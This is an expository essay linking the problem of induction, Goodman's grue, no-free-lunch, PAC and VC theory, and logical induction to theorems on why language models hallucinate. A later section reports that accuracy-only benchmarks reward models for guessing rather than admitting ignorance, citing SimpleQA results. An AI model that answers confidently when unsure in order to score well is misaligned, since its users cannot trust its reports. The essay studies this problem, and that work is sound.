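Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, sets out the argument with Hume's own example. All the bread of a certain appearance that a person has eaten so far has been nourishing, so they expect the next loaf that looks like it to be nourishing too. Simplified slightly, the case against this expectation goes as follows:

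1. The inference presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson calls this the uniformity principle.
2. Any argument for the uniformity principle uses either reasoning alone or experience.
3. Reasoning alone can only establish claims whose denial is a contradiction, and it is no contradiction to suppose that the course of nature will change.
4. Every argument from experience already presupposes the uniformity principle, so using one to support the principle would be circular.
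5. There is therefore no argument for the uniformity principle, and the expectation about the next loaf is unjustified.

Someone who trusts a language model because it has been right so far is relying on the kind of argument that step 4 rejects.

Hume didn't want people to stop expecting bread to nourish them. He thought that habit produces these expectations, and that it may serve people better than reasoning would. But whoever builds a learning machine has to choose how it forms expectations. Huber (2017) remarks in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* that people can be good at induction without knowing how it works or whether it is justified, but that they need to know this to delegate it to computers. "Need" is too strong, since developers have delegated a great deal of induction without an agreed justification. A justification would still help them predict when failures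 will occur.

Some philosophers reject the question. Peter Strawson thought that it rests on a conceptual misunderstanding, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*. Henderson describes a more useful response, that step 3 rules out proving that the next loaf *will* nourish but not proving that it is *likely* to. Learning theorists try to prove claims of this weaker kind.

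Nelson Goodman found a second difficulty, which is that the uniformity principle doesn't determine which resemblances will continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) quotes his definition of "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain time t and to blue things not examined before t. If t is the start of 2100, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Emeralds first examined in 2100 will be green if they resemble the earlier ones in being green, but blue if they resemble them in being grue.

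"Grue" can't be dismissed as artificial just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions mention a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. Suppose a community grows up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to all others if they are green. These people would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of "green" mentions a date. The examples don't determine which word to extend to new cases, so the learner's inductive bias has to. Nearly all people share a bias towards green, but a machine's bias depends on its design and training.

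### Deduction has a circle of its own

Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise suggests that deduction, like induction, involves a leap of faith. The tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It does not accept (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise asks him to write this down as a further premise, C, and accepts it. But it still doesn't accept Z, because it hasn't yet granted that if A, B and C are all true, Z must be true. Achilles writes that down as D, but the same objection applies again, so the list of premises grows for ever.

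The usual lesson is that a reasoner has to apply a rule of inference, and that adding the rule to the premises doesn't replace applying it. Programmers who write proof checkers follow this lesson by making the program carry out the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", because adding axioms would not make it conclude anything.

Logicians call that step modus ponens. Haack (1976), in *The Justification of Deduction*, argued that the attempt to justify deduction runs into problems like Hume's. The inductive argument that modus ponens has never yet led from truths to a falsehood seems too weak to support a guarantee. A deductive argument is circular, because its last step is itself an instance of modus ponens: suppose "P" and "if P then Q" are both true; if they are both true, then by the meaning of "if", "Q" is true; so "Q" is true.

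To show how little such an argument achieves, Haack gave a parallel defence of a bad rule she called "modus morons", which concludes "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q". This is the mistake of inferring heavy snow from closed schools. Suppose "if P then Q" and "Q" are both true. By the meaning of "if", if "P" is true then "Q" is true. "Q" is true, so "P" is true. The last step of this defence uses modus morons, just as the other defence used modus ponens.

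Michael Dummett argued in 1973 that a circular argument can explain a rule to people who already accept it, even though it could not persuade a sceptic. Haack objected in 1982 that this would make any universally accepted belief justified. A more practical reply is that modus morons has counterexamples, such as a power cut that closes the schools, whereas modus ponens has no known counterexamples after centuries of use on ordinary statements. But that is an inductive argument for a deductive rule. Huber accepts arguments of this sort. He holds that a rule is only ever justified as a means to some end, and that an inductive argument can justify deduction relative to one end while a deductive argument can justify induction relative to another. He says this is not circular because the ends differ. No argument, including this one, could persuade a sceptic who rejects both kinds of inference.

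Sound deductive rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, but induction can, however careful the learner is.

### No free lunch

Goodman's point has a mathematical counterpart. Suppose a learner has seen any number of labelled examples and three cases remain, each with the answer yes or no. The three answers could turn out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. Whatever the learner predicts for a case, it will be right in exactly four of the eight. Its accuracy averaged over all eight is therefore 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin, however carefully it studied the examples.

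David Wolpert and others proved general versions of this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, in the 1990s. The average is less damaging than it sounds, because it gives all eight labellings equal weight. That amounts to assuming that the answer in one case gives no information about the answer in another, which would make learning impossible.

*Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) uses a version that doesn't involve averages. For every learner, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. In the example with three cases, whatever the learner predicts, one of the eight labellings makes all its predictions wrong, and another learner that predicted that labelling would get everything right. Any guarantee that a learner will do well therefore has to assume something about the world.

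### A guarantee for a limited set of rules

In a second paper, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg gives the example of an underwater camera that photographs whatever moves past it in a river. A conservation group wants a program to count the seabass. People label some of the pictures by hand, and software measures each picture's brightness and the size of its main object.

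Suppose the program may use only rules that label a picture "seabass" if the object is larger than one cut-off and the picture is brighter than another, with 1,024 possible settings for each cut-off. This gives 1,024 × 1,024 = 2²⁰ rules, a little over a million. The program adopts the first rule it finds that fits every labelled picture.

Write |H| for the number of rules in the class, ε for the error rate that the group will tolerate on new pictures, and δ for the risk it will accept of an unrepresentative sample. Two assumptions are needed. One of the rules must be exactly right, and the labelled and new pictures must all be independent random draws from the same source. It is then enough to label m pictures, where

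m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the adopted rule will be wrong about at most a fraction ε of new pictures. For |H| = 2²⁰, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is (13.86 + 4.61)/0.05 = 369.4, so 370 labelled pictures are enough.

To prove this, we call a rule bad if it is wrong about more than 5 per cent of pictures. The chance that a bad rule gets one random picture right is below 0.95, so its chance of fitting all 370 is below 0.95³⁷⁰, which is about 6 in a billion. There are at most 2²⁰ bad rules, so the chance that even one of them fits the whole sample is below 2²⁰ times that figure, or about 0.6 per cent. In the other 99.4 per cent of samples, any rule that fits is wrong about at most 5 per cent of pictures, so the program can adopt any of them.

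The number of rules has little effect on how many pictures are needed. Squaring it, to 2⁴⁰, raises the requirement only from 370 to 647. The tolerated error has a larger effect, since halving it to 2.5 per cent doubles the original 370 to 739.

Leslie Valiant introduced guarantees of this kind, known as PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees, in 1984. They are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because the designer restricts the possible rules before seeing any pictures. There are 2³⁷⁰ ways to label 370 pictures, and choosing this class of rules excludes all but about a million of them. The guarantees don't refute Hume either, because one of their premises concerns pictures that nobody has taken yet.

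### What is lost when an assumption fails

If the program measures only size and brightness, a large salmon may look the same as a seabass, and no pair of cut-offs is exactly right. Learning theorists can drop the assumption that some rule is exactly right, but they get a weaker guarantee, that the adopted rule's error rate will probably be within ε of that of the best rule in the class. This also takes more data, because the program must compare rules that all make some mistakes. With the same figures as before, the standard bound rises from 370 pictures to about 15,300.

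The best rule in the class may still be poor. If it is wrong about 20 per cent of pictures, the guarantee allows the adopted rule an error rate of up to 25 per cent. Sterkenburg distinguishes the error of the best rule from the gap between that rule and the adopted one. More data can reduce the gap, but only a different class can reduce the error of the best rule. The group would probably notice if the best rule were poor, because with this much data the error on the labelled pictures is likely to be close to the error on new ones.

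The guarantee no longer applies if the new pictures come from a different source. Suppose the adopted rule is wrong only about pictures taken in muddy water, which made up 4 per cent of the labelled pictures. Its error rate is then 4 per cent, which the group can accept. After a week of storms, all the pictures are muddy and the rule is wrong every time. A model that learned to add three-digit binary numbers has a similar problem with longer numbers, and researchers have measured how such models fail.

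Grue is the extreme case. Suppose a class contains the rules "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", and all the examples date from before t. Both rules fit every example, and would fit a million more from the same period. The guarantee holds for both, because both are right about emeralds examined before t, but one of them is wrong about every emerald first examined later. Sterkenburg therefore describes the assumption of a common source as a kind of uniformity-of-nature assumption. PAC theory makes Hume's principle an explicit premise but doesn't prove it. Engineers can partly check the premise by comparing new inputs with old ones.

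Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee only describes how often the method succeeds across all the samples that the group might have drawn. It doesn't follow that the particular rule the program adopted has a 99 per cent chance of being good, and Sterkenburg says that this conclusion would need a further argument. The guarantee also doesn't identify which answers are wrong. "Right" here means agreeing with the labels, so if the people who labelled the pictures always mistook young seabass for another fish, the program could satisfy the guarantee by repeating their mistake.

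### Classes with infinitely many rules

If each cut-off can be any number, the class is infinite and the formula with ln|H| gives no useful bound. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this in 1971 by counting how many different labellings the rules can produce. A class *shatters* a set of cases if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some rule in the class gives those labels. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it can shatter.

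Some rules use a single cut-off, such as "yes if the fish is longer than c". One fish can get either label, depending on c, but no cut-off gives yes for the shorter of two fish and no for the longer. These rules therefore have a VC dimension of 1, although c can take infinitely many values. Straight lines that divide a flat surface into a yes side and a no side have a VC dimension of 3. The number of adjustable parameters is a poor guide to the VC dimension. Sine waves of adjustable frequency have only one parameter, but their VC dimension is infinite because a fast enough wave can produce any labelling of suitably placed points.

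The central theorem of the field is that a class is learnable with a PAC guarantee, whatever the source of the data, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The number of examples required grows roughly in proportion to the dimension. If a class can shatter sets of any size, then however many examples a learner sees, their labels may rule out nothing about the remaining cases.

Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni brought these results to philosophers in *Reliable Reasoning* (2007). They treated the problem of induction as a question about which methods are reliable, which mathematics can partly answer. Karl Popper had linked how easily observations could refute a theory to its number of adjustable parameters, and they proposed VC dimension as a better measure. The sine waves support their proposal. A theory that could have fitted any result gains nothing from fitting the actual one, and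 counting parameters would wrongly class the sine waves as easy to refute.

In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected to using such results to defend a preference for simple rules. The results show that if someone picks a small class of rules in advance, and one of them happens to fit the data closely, that rule will probably do well on new data too. But they don't show which class to pick, and a small class of very complicated rules gets the same guarantee as a small class of simple ones.

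Sterkenburg accepts both points and argues that a real justification remains. The procedure "adopt the rule in the class that best fits the data" takes two inputs, the data and the class. The no-free-lunch result shows that for any fixed class, the procedure does badly in some situations. That is compatible with the claim that for *every* class of finite VC dimension, the procedure will probably get close to the best rule in that class. People who already have reason to think that their class contains a good rule therefore have reason to trust the result. This guarantee would not help someone with no prior beliefs, but nobody is in that position. Sterkenburg also draws from it a limited argument for simple classes, though not for simple individual rules: people who want the guarantee should express their prior beliefs as a class of low VC dimension, as far as those beliefs allow.

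This works well for the seabass, where a biologist could say whether size and brightness are likely to be enough. It helps less with a neural network. As Sterkenburg concedes, developers choose network designs largely by trial and error, and nobody understands the resulting biases well. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each can express up to 2 to the power of 32 million rules. At 5 per cent error, the finite-class formula would require about 440 million examples. Yet networks of roughly this size have learned from 50,000 examples to sort small photographs into ten categories, with error rates below 10 per cent. The formula is correct, but it has to cover the worst possible source of data, which makes it far too loose to explain why networks succeed.

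Developers mostly rely on testing instead, where the theory is much more useful. After training, the model is a single fixed rule, so the size of the class no longer matters. A test on about 4,600 cases will, with 95 per cent probability, give an error rate within two percentage points of the true one. This holds for any model, however its developers made it, provided that the test cases are independent of the training data and come from the same source as the cases people will use the model for.

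### Guarantees without a deadline

PAC guarantees include a number of examples that is enough for learning. Formal learning theory began with work by Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold in the 1960s, and Kevin Kelly later developed it. Its guarantees are only that a learner will eventually settle on the right answer and keep to it, but they don't depend on random sampling.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. A bold method answers yes after the first black raven and changes to no if a non-black raven turns up. A sceptical method never goes beyond the evidence, so it answers no if a non-black raven turns up and otherwise gives no answer. The bold method ends up right whatever the ravens are like, whereas the sceptical method never gives an answer if all ravens are black. This is a deductive argument for an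 inductive method, of the kind Huber has in mind, and it does not assume that nature is uniform.

The aim of reaching the truth with as few changes of mind as possible gives an answer to Goodman's riddle. Suppose that emeralds are either all green or all grue, meaning green if examined before some date t and blue otherwise, and that the learner doesn't know t. A learner that predicts green until a blue emerald appears will reach the truth and change its mind at most once. If a learner starts by predicting grue with an early date, and that date passes with emeralds still green, it has to switch to "all green" at some point, and a blue emerald could then force a second change. Predicting green is therefore the better policy, and a speaker of the grue language would have to agree. But the result depends on which possibilities are open, and for some other sets of possibilities the same reasoning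 favours grue.

The drawback is that the learner can't tell when it has reached the right answer. William James described this as "no bell tolls". The ornithologist's yes may be final, or the next raven may refute it, so the theory gives no assurance to someone who needs an answer today.

Some learning problems have no solution even with unlimited time. Gold's 1967 example was a child who hears grammatical sentences but is never corrected. The child's language could be any finite set of sentences or one particular infinite language. If the child never guesses the infinite language, it fails when that language is the right one. If it settles on the infinite language after hearing some list of sentences, those sentences might be the whole of a finite language, and hearing them again would give it no reason to change its guess. In 1969 James Horning showed that statistics can help. A learner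 can identify grammars of a common type if sentences arrive with fixed probabilities, because a sentence's continued absence is then evidence that it isn't part of the language.

Putnam gave a more general argument, which applies to any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. A second program can run the predictor and print whichever digit it did not predict. The resulting sequence follows an exact rule, yet the predictor gets every digit wrong.

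Ray Solomonoff's 1964 prediction method avoids Putnam's trap only because no computer can run it. It considers every possible program, gives a program of L bits the weight 2⁻ᴸ, and predicts the next digit from the combined weight of the programs whose output matches the data so far. Its main virtue, according to *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), is that it predicts as well as any computable predictor, apart from a constant amount of error.

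If, for example, a 20-bit program produces the sequence, the product of the probabilities that the method gave to the correct digits can never fall below 2⁻²⁰, because that program always matches the data and contributes at least that weight. The product at least halves each time the method gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 20 times, however long the sequence goes on.

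Applying the method exactly would require knowing which programs will ever print a matching digit, and no general procedure can determine this. The method is also still biased, because a program's length depends on the programming language. In a language with a short command for "grue", the grue hypothesis gets more weight than the green one. Changing the language changes lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount could exceed the number of examples anyone will ever see.

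### Norton's local facts

John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks the search for a universal method was a mistake. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) he compared two inferences of the same form. One goes from "some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C" to "all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C", and the other does the same for wax and 91°C. The first inference is strong and the second is weak, because samples of a chemical element generally share a melting point, whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures. No rule about the form of inferences can explain this difference. On Norton's view, an induction can be justified only by facts about its subject.

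Critics reply that people learned these facts by induction too, so Hume's regress starts again. Norton answers that inductive claims support one another like the stones of an arch, and that none has to come first. Philosophers have long disputed whether mutual support is enough, and his theory doesn't settle the question. But he and Sterkenburg agree that the success of an induction depends on assumptions about the particular subject, which is the point that matters most for machines. They differ over whether a general procedure adds anything. Sterkenburg has the better case here, because the figure of 370 pictures follows from the mathematics and no fact about fish would have supplied it.

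Norton's theory helps explain why a model's reliability varies so much between topics. Facts about grammar support extrapolating from one English verb to another, but no such facts support extrapolating from ten thousand people's birthdays to a stranger's. A single entry in a civil register would give the stranger's birthday. A single accuracy figure for a model averages over both kinds of question.

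### Learning about logical facts

In all these cases the learner lacks observations, whereas someone who wants the 87,653rd digit of π lacks only the time to compute it, since the definition of π already determines the digit. Ordinary probability theory can't represent uncertainty that comes only from a lack of time. Suppose the digit is 7. Then "the digit is 7" follows logically from "1 + 1 = 2", as every mathematical truth does, and a statement can't be less probable than one that entails it. A perfect probabilistic reasoner would therefore have to be as certain of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

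Garrabrant and colleagues set a standard for reasoners that need time to think. Each day, a slow theorem prover adds newly proved sentences to a list. The reasoner gives each mathematical sentence a price between 0 and 1 dollar, which serves as its probability. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Traders are programs that place orders based on past prices. They must be efficient, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit is a *logical inductor*.

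Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover proves the sentence on day 10, the trader has spent 5 dollars by then, which is the most it could have lost. Each share it buys after that costs 50 cents and is worth a dollar, so its profit grows without limit and the reasoner is not a logical inductor.

Many good properties follow from this requirement. The price of a sentence has to settle, because if it swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60. The price of a provable sentence has to settle at a dollar. A reasoner could achieve that much just by pricing every sentence at zero until a proof appears, but a logical inductor also has to recognise patterns before the proofs arrive.

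A program might always output 0, 1 or 2 without anyone being able to prove that it does so for every input. One can prove it for a particular input n by running the program, but this takes longer as n grows and may take centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price a logical inductor gives on day n to the statement "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" approaches a dollar as n increases. If it did not, a trader could keep making money by buying underpriced shares and waiting for the program to finish. When no efficient method can find a pattern, the price has to reflect how often such statements are true. If the late digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "the nth digit is 7" approaches 10 cents.

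Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's trust in the formulas of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no rigorous proofs. In their telling, once Hardy had verified enough of the formulas, he began to believe new ones that he couldn't prove. His confidence was well judged, but it was inductive. The same could be true of a machine's confidence, so being good at telling true theorems from false ones doesn't show that a model can prove them.

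Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the standard. Each day it combines a growing number of traders into one firm and looks for prices at which the firm can make almost no money. Such prices exist because the rules require traders to respond smoothly to price changes. This requirement matters for sentences about their own price, such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it; if it were clearly above, they would sell. The price of such sentences therefore converges on 50 cents.

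The algorithm relies on deduction as well as induction. It takes the theorem prover's output as true, and according to *Market Logic I*, a later discussion of the method, the algorithm's prices come to approximate the laws of probability only because the set-up assumes classical logic. The result therefore gives someone who doubts modus ponens no reason to accept it.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes enormous amounts of computing on simulated traders, and it doesn't choose which questions to work on. Its good properties also hold only eventually, and no program can calculate in general how long they take to appear. A program that could calculate how many days the price of any provable sentence takes to come within a given distance of a dollar could be used to decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible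 for any theory rich enough to describe computer programs. So someone who sees a price of 99 cents today can't tell from the theory whether a proof is coming, and has to wait for the theorem prover.

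## Why a model fitted well to true text still states falsehoods

A language model has a harder task than the seabass program, because it has to produce statements itself rather than label pictures that somebody else supplies. Kalai and Vempala proved that, for one kind of fact, a model trained only on true statements and fitted to them well may not produce mostly true ones. Their theorem gives a minimum rate at which base models of any design hallucinate, meaning that they produce plausible falsehoods.

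### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A model that predicts such sentences well is useful in a phone keyboard, where it can suggest "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But if it writes new sentences like this by drawing words from its predictions, nearly all of them will be false, because most people did not eat most dishes in most places. Kalai and Vempala call facts about who ate what arbitrary, because no rule determines them, and contrast them with systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which a learner can work out once it knows how to compare numbers.

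Their setting is easier for the model than real conditions are. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the documents are independent draws from a source that never changes, and no user writes a misleading prompt. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next fact from this source is absent from the training text. Nobody can observe it directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

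To see why this works, we can remove one training example at random. Its fact will be missing from the rest only if it appeared once. So if 20 per cent of the examples state facts that appear only once, the removed example has a 20 per cent chance of being new to the rest, and the next fact from the source has about the same chance of being new.

A model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if the statements to which it gives the same probability occur in the source about that often on average. A calibrated model must therefore give at least about 20 per cent of its probability to statements absent from its training data. Some of these are true, but the false ones vastly outnumber them and the model cannot distinguish the two, so nearly all of the 20 per cent goes to falsehoods.

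For n training examples, the simplest version of the theorem holds for at least 99 per cent of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

With a million examples, the last term is only 0.007. The term before it is negligible in the sandwich example, where each fact has an enormous number of false versions, but not in the birthday example, where each true date has only 364 false ones. There the term is 300/364, or 0.82, so the formula does not guarantee any errors when 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, a problem that a later theorem fixed.

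The bound can't be made much higher in general, because Kalai and Vempala describe a simple calibrated model whose hallucination rate never exceeds the share of facts seen only once in training. The model memorises its training facts and otherwise guesses.

The theorem also doesn't explain some familiar hallucinations. Early chatbots often invented references to articles, but a real article tends to appear many times, on its authors' web pages and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that those errors weren't statistically inevitable, and suggest that the models may have lacked the capacity to store so many titles.

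Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation by controlling how often facts were repeated. They trained simple Markov chains on 10,000 examples of film facts, each giving an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The hallucination rate could stay below that share because miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration.

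They then deliberately miscalibrated models by giving some training examples extra weight. Repeating as little as 5 per cent of the examples cut hallucinations by up to 40 per cent without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. This is a reason to reconsider the usual practice of removing duplicates from training text, at least for text that states facts.

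### Turning a language model into a classifier

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues derived a more general bound by comparing writing statements with sorting them into valid statements and errors. A model that writes only valid statements must in some sense be able to tell them from errors, so a model that is bad at sorting will also write errors.

Let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible errors, with sizes |V| and |E|. The source of the training text produces only members of V. The model gives each response x a probability q(x), and err is the total probability it gives to errors, which is the share of its output that is wrong.

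The sorting task is called Is-It-Valid. Half of its cases are responses from the source, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E. A language model can do this task without extra training by classifying x as valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E| and as an error otherwise. The share of cases it gets wrong is err_iiv.

The last quantity, δ, measures miscalibration at that threshold. Take all the responses that the model classes as valid. δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives them and the share of the source's text that they make up. Then

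err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Suppose the model gets 10 per cent of the sorting cases wrong, there are 200 errors for each valid response, and δ is 0.02. The bound is 2 × 0.10 − 0.005 − 0.02 = 0.175, so at least 17.5 per cent of the model's output is wrong.

The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. If the model classes an error as valid, it generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. The same error appears in the sorting task with probability 1/(2|E|), so the error adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

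The model can also class valid responses as errors. Suppose these make up a share b of the source's text. They add b/2 to err_iiv, because only half the cases come from the source. By the definition of δ, the model must give at least b − δ of its own probability to responses at or below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of this can go to valid responses, since there are |V| of them and each gets no more than 1/|E|, so at least b − δ − |V|/|E| goes to errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

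For a birthday, the bound is almost exact. A model that has no information about the woman born on 12 October gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classes all 365 dates as errors. It is wrong about the true date, which makes up half the cases, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date passes the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 per cent, and the actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726 per cent.

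Next-token training tends to make δ small. If a model gave too little total probability to the responses above the threshold, multiplying those probabilities by a single factor and rescaling all probabilities to sum to one would lower the training penalty. Once training has settled, the model should already include that improvement. Later training is designed for other goals, and OpenAI's published results for GPT-4, a 2023 model, show worse calibration on a multiple-choice test after it.

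Kalai and colleagues used the sorting argument to improve the theorem about one-off facts. Their version covers prompts, and it allows the training text to contain "I don't know" as an answer. If N is the number of training examples, it states that for at least 99 per cent of training sets

err ≥ share answered once − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates and 20 per cent of examples answering a question that no other example answers, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18 per cent, less δ. So adding admissions of ignorance to the training text does not remove the problem, because a model that fits the text will still name a date as often as the text does.

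The sorting argument also covers errors unrelated to rare facts, such as the mistakes a Markov chain makes when the word that matters is too far back, or mistakes in counting letters. In 2025, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3". The model receives text as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Better models can fix errors like this, though none can work out a birthday that isn't in the data.

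### Why grading keeps the guesses coming

These bounds apply to base models. Later training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, and has partly done so. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models discourage such answers.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance c of being right then averages c points by guessing, so guessing always scores better than declining. If a wrong answer instead loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing averages c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) points, which is above zero only if c is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right averages 0.6 points by guessing under the usual scoring, but 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points under the penalty.

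Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still score "I don't know" lower than an answer containing factual errors.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini was right on 20.6 per cent and wrong on 76.8 per cent. GPT-5-mini, a later model, was right on 16.0 per cent, wrong on 20.8 per cent, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, it scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. When the researchers stated in the prompt that declining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and was right on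 21.8 per cent, against 20.2 per cent for o4-mini, which suggests that its accuracy had been lower because it declined more questions, not because it was less able to answer correctly.

They propose stating the scoring in the question and varying the penalty. To test this, they had four models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this precaution reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, fell from 71 to 61 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop the precaution.

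When the scoring was stated, using two answers raised every model's score at every penalty. (At a penalty of zero, the model picked the better answer instead of declining.) Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Accuracy scores clearly reward guessing, but the evidence that this is the main reason hallucinations persist is weaker. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on ordinary SimpleQA, so developers evidently care about more than accuracy. Changing the scoring also helps only as far as a model can estimate its own chance of being right. The negative scores show that those four models often estimated it badly, even when they were given the scoring rule.

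### Giving up calibration is not enough

A base model that never erred on arbitrary facts would have to be badly calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that bad calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination. They replaced calibration with a simpler property, *innovation*, the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data.

If at most K statements are true, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training data, then each of the |U| unseen statements is true with a probability of at most K/|U|. A model that gives any probability to an unseen statement therefore has at least a 1 − K/|U| chance of giving some probability to a falsehood. Conversely, if all the training data is true, every falsehood is unseen, so a model that gives any probability to a falsehood also gives some to an unseen statement.

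They also show that, with a probability of at least 1 − η, falsehoods make up at least 1 − K/(η|U|) of the innovation. Suppose at most one unseen statement in a thousand is true and η = 0.05. Then the share is at least 1 − 0.001/0.05 = 0.98. If 10 per cent of a model's output is new, at least 9.8 per cent of its output is false, with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The size of the training set doesn't appear separately in this formula, so collecting more text helps only if it reduces the innovation. This may also be why Miao and Kearns's repeated examples worked, since extra weight on seen facts leaves less probability for unseen statements.

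Das and Srivastava's own experiment is only weak support because it didn't test whether text was true. They trained Markov chains on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of new text in the output closely tracked the share that judges rejected. The judgments, which came from one set of human labels and four language models, were about whether a text could be a review.

The theorem relies mainly on the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic. "572 < 120,523" may be missing from a training set, but a learner that can compare numbers can still work out that it is true. Das and Srivastava also prove a version in which some unseen statements can be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, with K/|U| replaced by rK/|U|. If a rule makes even one unseen statement certain, rK/|U| is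 at least 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. "Innovation" in this sense leads to falsehoods when a model has no basis for its new statements, but rules such as those of arithmetic can provide one.

### Validity against breadth

Other results don't involve probability and build on the case of Gold's child, who hears only correct sentences and may never be able to identify the language. According to Das and Srivastava, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that producing sentences is easier than identifying the language, because a learner in the child's position can eventually produce new strings that all belong to it.

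According to Kalai and colleagues, this work and a 2025 paper by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas show that, for many families of languages, a model that generalises beyond its data must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

A small example shows where the conflict comes from, though it doesn't prove the theorem. Suppose the valid numbers are either all the even numbers or only the multiples of 8, and a learner has seen 8, 24 and 40. If it produces only multiples of 8, it will never be wrong, but it may leave out most of the valid numbers. If it also produces 2 and 6, it covers more but may be wrong. Seeing a 10 would show that all even numbers are valid, but no list of multiples of 8, however long, would strictly rule out that possibility.

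Not answering questions about obscure people is a cautious approach for a language model, but it would have guessed some of the dates correctly.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

People often cite these theorems to support the claim in the title of a 2024 *Scientific American* article, "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating". In one sense the claim is trivially true of many models. Softmax gives every string some positive probability, so a model that draws its words at random could in principle write any falsehood. But Kalai and Vempala point out that if that probability is small, hallucinations will be rare. They also warn readers not to take their own result to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

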